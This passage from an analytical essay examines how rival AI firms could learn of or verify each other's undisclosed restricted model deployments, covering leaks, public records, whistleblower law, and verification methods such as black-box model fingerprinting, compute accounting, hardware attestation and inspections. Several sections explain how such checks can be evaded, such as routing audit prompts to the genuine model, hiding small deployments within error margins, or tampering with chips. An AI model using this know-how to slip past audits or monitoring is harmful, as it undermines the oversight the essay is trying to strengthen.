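*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's blog software made uploaded files public unless somebody changed the setting, and that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search for them. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, separately found and reviewed the material. One file was a draft announcement of the new model, with a plan to give it first to a small group of early-access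 users.

Another described a retreat at a country house where European chief executives would experience "unreleased Claude capabilities". This shows how casually a developer may let prospective customers see a model that the public doesn't know about, although a demonstration is hardly a deployment.

When Fortune asked about the files, Anthropic confirmed that early-access customers were trying the model and called this "standard practice across the industry". That remark may be more informative than the leak, because if developers routinely let customers try unreleased models, many such trials must have gone unreported. Many were probably short and harmless, and some would count as evaluation by a strict definition, but firm B could not check which ones.

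### The National Security Agency

On April 16, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing how to deploy Mythos Preview within the federal government. Three days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was already using it. One said it was being used more widely within the Defense Department.

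The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. An outsider would reasonably have assumed that no part of the department was a new Anthropic customer. A public dispute between a developer and a government is evidently poor evidence that the government isn't using the developer's models.

Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment to Axios. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) repeated the claim but could not verify it. A second source makes the claim more credible, but both sources may have gotten their information from the same place. It is also unclear how the NSA was using the model. Other organizations mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems, and the NSA may have been doing only that.

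Axios reported that around 40 organizations had access, somewhat fewer than Anthropic's own announcement implies, and that Anthropic had announced only 12 of them. By either count, most customers of this well-known program were anonymous.

### GPT-5.6

News of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview leaked fastest. Altman told staff about it at a question-and-answer session on Wednesday, June 24, and wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Information reported both that Thursday, citing two people familiar with the session. Axios followed the same day, citing its own source, who said officials had already previewed the model's abilities. The preview opened on Friday.

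The leak was a weak test of secrecy because OpenAI itself confirmed the preview at launch the next day. Altman had also told the whole staff, so he can't have expected the plan to stay private for long. The leak mainly added the detail about approving customers one by one, which OpenAI left out of its public statement.

### What government records would show

Firm B could search public records regularly instead of waiting for a leak. American records are fairly good by international standards, but they describe contracts and services more often than models.

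**Contract databases.** The US government publishes most of its contracts on USAspending.gov, listing the supplier, the agency, the amount and a short description. A search would probably turn up a large direct contract between a developer and a civilian agency. Defense Department contracts appear after a 90-day delay, and classified contracts don't appear at all. If the government buys a model through Palantir or a cloud provider, the entry may name only that company, so a search for Anthropic could have missed Claude's use on Palantir's platform. A contract also shows what an agency may buy, but not whether anyone has started using it.

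Outsiders can obtain the contracts themselves through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document from early 2026 that was obtained through a lawsuit under the act. The document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". This definition describes special versions for one customer, which a rival would want to know about.

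OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this was a draft and that the final contract doesn't contain the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said that it wasn't the final one. The government promised the correct document without giving a date. OpenAI's denial is specific enough to take seriously, but nobody outside can check it until the government releases the text. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

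The contract update for classified networks, signed on February 27, has a section under the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of the section's text. The public learned only that the two sides agreed on something under that heading, and learning this took a lawsuit and about six months.

The government publishes a list of the cloud services that have its security authorization for unclassified use. For classified work, outsiders depend mostly on companies' announcements and press reports.

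Authorization records can mislead anyone who looks up the wrong name. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, from February 2026, noted that ChatGPT, unlike Claude, had no clearance for top-secret work. But Microsoft's service, which runs OpenAI's models, had been authorized for top-secret work for about a year. An authorization can also come long after a model is installed, as it did with GPT-4 on Microsoft's top-secret cloud. It usually applies to a service, and the provider may later add other models to that service.

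Most federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. An entry might show that a health agency uses a particular company's model to summarize documents, but it may not give the version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories, and other agencies leave out their national security systems. The inventories are therefore most complete for the agencies least likely to get a withheld model early. A preview as short as GPT-5.6's would also usually be over before the next inventory came out.

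### What companies publish

The transparency reports that California's SB 53 requires should be the best ongoing source of information about restricted deployments, because the law counts supplying a model to a single customer as deployment. Developers have published at least two documents of this kind about models that only partners could use. One is the system card for Mythos Preview, which is 244 pages long according to *Overview*, a wiki about the model. The other covers both the public Fable 5 and the partner-only Mythos 5.

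In that second card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing software exploits, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Fable 5, with its safeguards on, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on the same tests. Firm B could learn from such a card roughly how far ahead A's private customers were.

The card for Mythos Preview came out 12 days after the leak, so it revealed nothing new about the start of the partners' access. If a developer publishes no report, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law, qualified for an exception or deployed nothing.

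Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about important contracts and risks. Their securities filings might one day reveal a large restricted deployment, but so far none seems to have done so. Anthropic's 2026 application to go public was confidential, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. American rules let a company keep its draft filing private until shortly before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

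Even a public filing would probably leave out most customers. Accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. That is well below 10% of OpenAI's annual revenue, which is many times $1 billion.

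Customers sometimes want their access to a restricted model known and announce it themselves. Several Glasswing partners supplied testimonials for Anthropic's launch, and a startup that proved a famous conjecture with an unreleased model would have good reason to mention it. The NSA's British counterparts said that they had access to Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, while the NSA said nothing. Access to the same model can evidently be secret in one country and acknowledged in another, so a rival might learn more by watching all of a developer's customers than by watching the developer.

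A bank has less reason to disclose a deployment. It might not want competitors to know which model it uses, or criminals to know which system to attack, and its contract may forbid disclosure.

### Whistleblowers and the law

Insiders can reveal what no public record contains, but they take a risk. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he thought this might cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements.

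In an open letter in June 2024, he and other current and former employees complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies at fault. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised them, pointed out that whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity. Breaking a voluntary pledge usually isn't illegal, so if A's salesperson told B about the bank, A could probably fire the salesperson for revealing confidential information, even if A had plainly broken its promise.

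SB 53 has since given some employees more protection. It bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If A had written its pledge into the safety framework the act requires it to follow, breaking the pledge could violate the act, and an employee who reported it would have some protection.

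The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would leave out most salespeople and many engineers. It also applies only to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. Telling a journalist or a rival isn't protected, so the attorney general might learn about A's bank while B doesn't.

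The risk is much greater for classified deployments, because someone with a security clearance who told a reporter about one could go to prison. The law provides other channels, mainly inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress, but these exist to inform the government's own overseers, who would be very unlikely to pass the information on to another AI company.

### Why the cases can't give a detection rate

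The seven discoveries are not evidence that restricted deployments usually become public, because the table can include only those that did. The table would look the same if developers had made seven restricted deployments and outsiders had found all of them, or if developers had made seventy and outsiders had found a tenth.

The recorded delays are also biased, because recent deployments that will take a long time to become public are still missing. In early December 2026, a deployment that began that January could have a recorded delay of no more than eleven months. All the known deployments from 2026 became public within two months, while the two oldest cases took more than a year. Outsiders may be learning of deployments faster, since journalists now pay more attention to AI companies, but these dates aren't enough to show that.

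Attention is also uneven across developers. Every case involves a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and four involve Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon gave reporters and officials a reason to talk about the company. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may have made as many unpublicized deployments.

Ecologists have a way of estimating how many animals they haven't seen. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count the marked ones. If the first catch is n₁, the second is n₂, and m fish appear in both, the total is roughly:

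N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose reporters had uncovered ten deployments and court records had separately revealed ten, with five on both lists. The estimated total would be 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20. The two lists together contain fifteen, so about five would still be hidden.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a deployment more likely to be on the other. That condition fails here because Reuters repeated reports from Axios and The Wall Street Journal, and Axios credited The Information for the GPT-5.6 memo. Every source is also likely to miss the most secret deployments. Both problems make the lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the method would underestimate how many deployments remain hidden.

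Estimating what share of restricted deployments become public would require a complete list of such deployments from some group of developers, compiled without relying on what had already leaked. An auditor with access to the companies' contracts could compile that list and count how many of the deployments had become public. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

### What the cases still support

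A few conclusions hold despite these problems because they need only one or two examples. The India test alone shows that a deployment can stay hidden for well over a year, even at a large company and even when members of the public are using the model. B therefore shouldn't take a year of silence as strong evidence that A has kept its pledge.

People with inside knowledge were the first public source in five of the seven cases, and only one of them, Kokotajlo, gave his name. The other two cases became public through a company announcement and a misconfigured website. None first became public through a contract database, a security authorization, an agency's inventory, an SB 53 report or a securities filing. Some of these sources are new, and SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so they may reveal more in future. For now, like court records and freedom-of-information requests, they are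 more useful for adding details about known deployments.

If news of restricted deployments comes mostly from people talking, a leak should be more likely when more people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k people reveals it that year is 1 − 0.999ᵏ, which is about 5% for 50 people, 39% for 500 and over 99% for 5,000. In practice, people who could go to prison for talking will be much more careful than employees who heard about a plan at a staff meeting. But the formula suggests why a preview with twenty companies is harder to hide than an arrangement with one customer's security team.

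Most of the cases in the table are early-access programs or military use. None are on-premises installations or private cloud instances for a single business. Either developers rarely supply withheld models in these ways, or outsiders rarely find out when they do. Developers have good reasons not to hand over their weights, which supports the first explanation. But these are also the arrangements that the fewest people would know about, and they would be unlikely to appear in any public record, so their absence from the table is weak evidence that they are rare.

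Firm B would therefore probably hear about A's preview, perhaps before it began, but might never get the full list of the twenty companies. It would have a fair chance of learning that A supplied a defense agency, especially if A wanted more government customers, but a much smaller chance of learning which model the agency had. A's system card might well mention the outside evaluator, since developers like to show that somebody has tested their models. B would be least likely to hear about the bank's copy of the model, even though A has the least control over that copy.

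## What it would take to verify a pledge that covers restricted deployments

Firm B would depend less on leaks if someone could check whether firm A was keeping its pledge. Most research on such checks is about treaties between states. The same methods could work between companies, but they are designed mainly for very large projects, and a restricted deployment can be tiny.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

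Baker and colleagues mostly limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, though they accept that a frontier model might be dangerous without running on a large scale. They also warn that checking only a company's public products will miss non-public deployments, such as a model running cyberattacks.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* why rules on use are hard to check. Inspectors have to know about every running copy of a model and confirm that the agreed oversight applies to each one, so the check fails if even one copy is undeclared.

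### Identifying a model from its answers

Different models write differently, so an auditor can sometimes identify a model from its answers alone. Researchers call this a black-box test because the tester can't see inside the system. They have mostly used it to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly answer with a cheaper one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several methods, including these:

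- **Asking the model what it is.** Models often named their family and developer, but they correctly answered questions about details such as their size less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama made this method much less accurate.
- **Training a classifier on samples of text.** Earlier researchers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed copies of themselves, accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing.
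- **Comparing the statistics of many answers.** This gets harder if the seller uses the substitute for only some requests.
- **Checking the probabilities behind each word.** This is more reliable, but many sellers don't reveal the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's programming interface gave them for the 20 likeliest words, and Anthropic's gave none.

A dishonest seller can also learn to recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose questions are hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The auditor runs an authentic copy of the model and compares its answers with the seller's.

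A newer test, from TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026), works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the seller a batch of prompts, typically 200, and keeps the answers.
2. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model over each answer to measure how surprising the text would be if that model had written it.
3. The auditor adjusts for the seller's settings. Honest sellers choose different "temperatures", which control how random a model's answers are, so the auditor finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks most typical.
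4. The auditor counts the answers that still look very unusual. If there are more than an honest seller would be likely to produce, the seller fails.

The score for each answer is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the average and variance of surprise over all the tokens the model could have produced there. A typical answer scores near zero, and the test counts answers that score above 3.

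TokenRhythm tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honestly selling one of two open models. The test wrongly failed each service at most 6.9% of the time. TokenRhythm then simulated sellers that used a substitute model for a tenth of their answers. The test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees paid to the seller and took a few minutes of computing.

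The test did much worse with one close relative of the advertised model, the previous release, when that release ran on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. The test never detected the substitution when a tenth of the answers came from the older release, and detected it only 7% of the time when a quarter did. When another company ran the same release, the test detected it 69% of the time at a tenth of answers, so a model's answers evidently depend partly on who runs it and how.

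Firm B couldn't run any of these tests by itself. It would need an authentic copy of A's withheld model for comparison, which A doesn't intend to provide. It would also need to send prompts to the suspected system, but it has no account on the twenty companies' preview and no connection to the agency's network. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect retesting public services to be of little use for treaties, because the strongest models may never be public.

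An auditor could do better if A supplied a reference copy and a customer lent the auditor an account. Even then, a version with further training might not match the reference, and a withheld model could be mistaken for A's public one if the two are very similar. The method is therefore best for confirming a specific suspicion, when the auditor already knows which customer to ask.

### Accounting for computing power

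Running a model takes chips and electricity, which are harder to hide than a contract. In compute accounting, an auditor works out how much computing a company's chips could have done and compares this with the work the company declares. If the declared work accounts for almost all of that capacity, too little is left for a large secret project.

Baker and colleagues describe how sensors could help an auditor check declared computing jobs. The auditor could count the hours each chip ran, estimate how much work efficient software would do in that time, and rerun random samples of the declared jobs to check that they were real. The auditor could also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern those jobs should produce.

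A restricted deployment may be too small to show up in these totals. Suppose a customer uses a billion tokens a day on a model with 200 billion active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses for each token. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so the daily work is:

10⁹ tokens × 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10²⁰ operations

Suppose also that firm A has 100,000 chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and A gets 40% of that in practice. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so A's daily supply is:

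10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The deployment uses about 0.01% of the total, or about twelve chips. Chips often run less efficiently when they generate text, but even if this deployment needed ten times as many, it would use only 0.1% of A's chips. If all twenty companies in the preview each sent a billion tokens a day and received 200 million, together they would use less than 0.3% of A's computing power.

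Ordinary variation is larger than that. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's chips ran 1–2% faster or slower depending on the time of day during Llama 3's training. Errors in the auditor's estimates matter even more. If the auditor assumes that A can use at most 40% of its chips' capacity and A actually uses 41%, A has about 2,400 chips' worth of hidden capacity, enough for more than 200 customers like the one above. Baker and colleagues also conclude that small deployments could be hidden within the sensors' margin of error.

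Three of the four channels have a simpler problem, which is that the model may run on somebody else's chips. A's accounts could balance even if the bank were running its copy on its own servers.

Compute accounting would be much more useful for a pledge that also restricted A's own use of the model. Training a successor takes thousands of chips for months, and compute accounting is designed to detect that kind of project.

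### Logging and attesting what the hardware runs

An auditor could learn more if the machines kept reliable records of which models they ran. Hardware attestation means that a chip produces a signed statement about its own software. Under the approach Baker and colleagues outline, it could work like this:

1. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot lets it load only approved system software.
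2. That software computes a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
3. The chip signs a certificate containing the hash, using a secret key that its owner can't read or copy.
4. The auditor compares the hash with that of the withheld model. The chip also keeps a secure count of its certificates, so A can't quietly delete one.

Inspecting random samples of a developer's computing work could reveal a deployment that compute accounting would miss, because the auditor looks for a particular model instead of a gap in the totals. Suppose the withheld model accounts for 0.01% of that work. With 30,000 samples, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). Baker and colleagues think that chip features and devices that tap the data between chips might be able to verify even small deployments, unlike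 the other four layers of verification they describe.

But the hash identifies only an exact copy. A version adapted for a defense agency would have different weights and therefore a different hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest signed version histories, which could show that one model is a slightly altered form of another. The certificate also doesn't identify the customer, so the auditor would need A's account records to tell whether A's staff or a preview partner was using a withheld model.

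The larger difficulty is that a determined owner may be able to tamper with the chips. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel module certified as highly secure. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations of AI chips would withstand such tampering. They estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

With separate recording devices, verifiers would not have to trust the AI chips. But the devices could keep only samples of the data, because a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

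Customers' prompts may also be secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers could store their own records and hand them over only for a check, or that companies could keep a small random sample for a few days. Protected hardware could then check the records and show the auditor only whether they pass. This might satisfy a hospital, but an intelligence agency would probably still object to any outsider choosing which of its prompts to examine.

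Another proposal would exempt customers with small amounts of data, since a large violation would need an impractical number of them to cooperate. A pledge that covers restricted deployments couldn't allow this exemption, because deploying to even one small customer would break the pledge.

### Inspectors and interviews

Inspections need less new technology. An inspector could visit a data center, count the chips, read the account records and ask engineers which customers they support. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programs could be ready within a year and would suit loosely worded promises, which are hard to check with technical tests.

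Arms control provides precedents for verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, a US-Soviet nuclear weapons treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities for inspection.

Secrecy has often prevented such inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that Soviet objections to inspections delayed Cold War agreements, and that the first agreements, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other remote methods. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The paper therefore recommends inspecting only the largest groups of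 AI chips. That is reasonable for a treaty on training, but it would exclude the bank's machines.

Military sites are even harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to build AI data centers away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors don't see unrelated secrets, and to keep AI chips apart from other computing. The commentary on the draft treaty mentions that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities, given the threat they could pose. That wouldn't necessarily rule out inspection, since START I allowed inspections even though it covered weapons. But separate buildings wouldn't help with firm A's defense agency, whose prompts are secret wherever the machines are.

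Interviews work best when a violation requires many people to take part. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But giving a bank a copy of the weights might involve only a few executives, a lawyer and some engineers. Baker and colleagues doubt that methods that rely on people, such as interviews, would be reliable for such small deployments.

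A financial audit might help more here than it would with a secret government project, because the bank pays for the model. An auditor who found a large payment could ask what the bank had bought. Company A might hide the sale inside a contract for public models, but someone there would then have to give the auditor a false account of it.

The table shows what each check could do in the four channels, assuming that firm A cooperates with an auditor.

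| Check | Classified network | Private cloud instance | Early-access program | On-premises installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the model from its answers | Possible only if the agency lets a cleared auditor send prompts | Possible with the customer's help | Possible if one participant lends an account | Possible if the customer admits the auditor, though an altered copy may not match |
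| Compute accounting | A's totals usually leave out the machines involved | The cloud provider's totals mix many customers | The deployment is in A's totals if A hosts it, but is probably too small to notice | A's totals leave out the customer's machines |
| Hardware attestation | The government would have to enroll its machines and share the results | Possible if the cloud provider takes part | The best fit, because A or its cloud partners run the machines | Suits a sealed appliance; the holder of an ordinary copy can run it on other hardware |
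| Inspectors and interviews | Only people with clearance could take part | Contracts and account records should identify the customer | Account records should list everyone admitted, and many people know | Few people know, so payments and contracts matter most |

### Terms that would make a pledge easier to check

Firms A and B can't make a small deployment easy to detect, but they can write a pledge that gives an auditor simpler questions to answer and access to the records needed to answer them.

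The firms could define deployment as letting anyone outside their staff use the model for that person's own work, much as some state laws do. The auditor would then only need to check a list of users. However, the rule would exclude some helpful customers, and the firms would have to decide whether contractors count as staff. The definition reveals no secrets, but checking it means showing somebody the customer list.

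The firms could write a list of permitted exceptions, such as testing or security work by organizations that maintain critical software. They would have to negotiate each exception, and a firm might describe an ordinary sale as a test, but an auditor could at least compare the sale with the list. Publishing the categories wouldn't identify anyone, although a category with only one plausible member nearly would.

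A could give confidential notice of each customer to an independent third party, which could tell B only how many customers there were and which exceptions they used. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar split for internal models, with non-disclosure agreements for outsiders who see the sensitive details. Competition law is another reason for rivals not to exchange customer lists directly.

The third party would need staff and very good security, because spies would want a list of everyone using the strongest models. Even if B saw only a number, it could guess why that number rose from zero to one just after a defense ministry announced a new AI program. A could reduce this risk by reporting only every few months, but B would then learn of changes later.

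Scher and Thiergart also describe cryptographic escrow, in which a company commits to an encrypted record now and reveals parts of it later. The company could add an entry for each customer on the day access began and disclose it a year later. It couldn't change the entry in the meantime, but it could still omit a customer from the record.

Notice would also help with promises that depend on what competitors do, such as Anthropic's promises to delay, because a company that knew how many exceptions its rivals were using would have to guess less.

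For classified work, the third party could employ auditors with security clearances, who could read the contract, inspect the system and report only whether the deployment complied with the pledge. Clearances take time, few people have both the clearance and the technical skill, and the agency would have to agree to the audit. The agency's strongest objection is that even confirming that a deployment exists may help an adversary.

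A company can give an outsider deep access without publishing its secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But he wasn't looking for hidden customers or testing a military agency's systems. If B were in another country, it might also distrust an auditor whom A's government had cleared. Baker and colleagues mention hiring citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, but a military agency probably wouldn't admit them.

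A could keep **a register of every copy of the weights**, recording where each copy is, who controls it and when it is deleted. Developers constantly copy weights between machines, so the register would have to list groups of machines instead of single chips. It would be most useful for checking the deployments to the bank and the defense agency. It wouldn't reveal the twenty companies' access, because they use a copy that A already holds.

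To show that no copies are missing from the register, A could limit how much data leaves its data centers. The weights of a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply that a group of 128 chips needs to send out only about 17 kilobytes of text a second. At that rate, copying the weights out would take about a year and a half, or about five weeks if someone compressed them to one bit per parameter. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so A would also need cameras and searches.

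Scher and Thiergart also raise the speculative idea of running a small but essential part of a model in a monitored data center, while the customer runs the rest. Every use of the model would then be visible at that data center. This might suit the bank, but not an air-gapped network, which can't connect to the data center.

The secrecy objection is that thieves could use a register to learn where to look. Baker and colleagues consider the related worry that a list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, but they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A's auditor could hold the register so that B never saw the locations.

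If a pledge set an end date for previews, an auditor could check it by trying a customer's account the day after, which is about the simplest check available. If the customer had its own copy of the model, the auditor could watch someone delete it but couldn't prove that no other copy existed. Disclosing the date would reveal little. However, customers would lose a tool they had started to rely on, and an agency might refuse one that its supplier could withdraw.

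The earlier views would accept different terms:

| Term | Restricted access is compatible with the pledge | Any use by an outside customer is deployment | National security use is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition based on users | Not on the wording argument; the purpose argument could accept it with exceptions | Yes; some would also count A's own staff | Only with an exception for defense |
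| List of exceptions | Yes, on the purpose argument | Yes, if the list is short and the firms agree on it in advance | Yes, if defense is on it |
| Confidential notice | Yes; it also answers the complaint that A misled B | Yes, but notice wouldn't excuse a sale outside the exceptions | Perhaps, if the notice omits the purpose of the work |
| Cleared auditors | Yes, as evidence that A's controls work | Yes, as a way to find hidden customers | Perhaps, if the government approves the auditors |
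| Register of copies | Useful for the purpose argument, irrelevant to the wording argument | Yes | Only if the government keeps the classified entries |
| End date for previews | Yes, if the preview is for a temporary purpose | Yes, for agreed exceptions | Probably not for systems that agencies depend on |

### A model clause

Firms A and B could combine most of these terms in a clause like this:

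> (1) Neither firm will let anyone outside its staff use a covered model or have a copy of its weights, except to test the model under a written plan or to fix flaws in critical software for up to 90 days. Every version made from a covered model is also covered. A company that only hosts the model for the firm is not an outside user. (2) Before access begins, the firm will tell the auditor in confidence who will get the model, for what purpose, where each copy will run and when access will end. Each month the firm will certify to the auditor that it is keeping this pledge, and the auditor will tell the other firm whether the firm certified and how many exceptions of each kind are in use. (3) If the law forces a firm to supply a covered model or forbids it to give notice, the firm will stop certifying, and the other firm may leave the pledge. (4) A firm that refuses the auditor a reasonable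 check breaks this pledge.

The fourth paragraph uses an idea from nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation. The auditor can easily tell whether A has opened its contracts, even though B may never be able to prove that A has no secret customer.

Under this clause, A may give the model to the outside evaluator if there is a written test plan and A has told the auditor. If the evaluator starts using the model for its own business, the exception no longer applies.

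Of the twenty companies, only those that fix flaws in critical software may use the model, and only for 90 days. If five qualify, A breaks the pledge by serving the other fifteen. The auditor could compare A's account records with A's notices and ask a few of the companies what they use the model for. B would learn that five security exceptions were in use, but not which companies had them.

The clause has no exception for defense, so A breaks it by choosing to sell the model to the agency. If the government compelled A to supply the model, A would stop certifying, and B could leave without learning which agency was involved. This could fail if the government also ordered A to keep certifying, which it might well do because B could tell from a missing certificate that something had happened. Supporters of separate treatment for national security would want to add defense to the exceptions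 in the first paragraph and have auditors with security clearances check that the agency used the model only for defense.

A breaks the clause when it gives the bank a copy of the weights, even if the bank never runs it. The auditor might find the sale through the register, the payments or an interview. If A left the copy out of the register and disguised the payment, the technical checks probably wouldn't find a dozen chips in the bank's building. But several people at A would then have to lie to the auditor, and A could no longer defend the sale by arguing about what "deploy" means.
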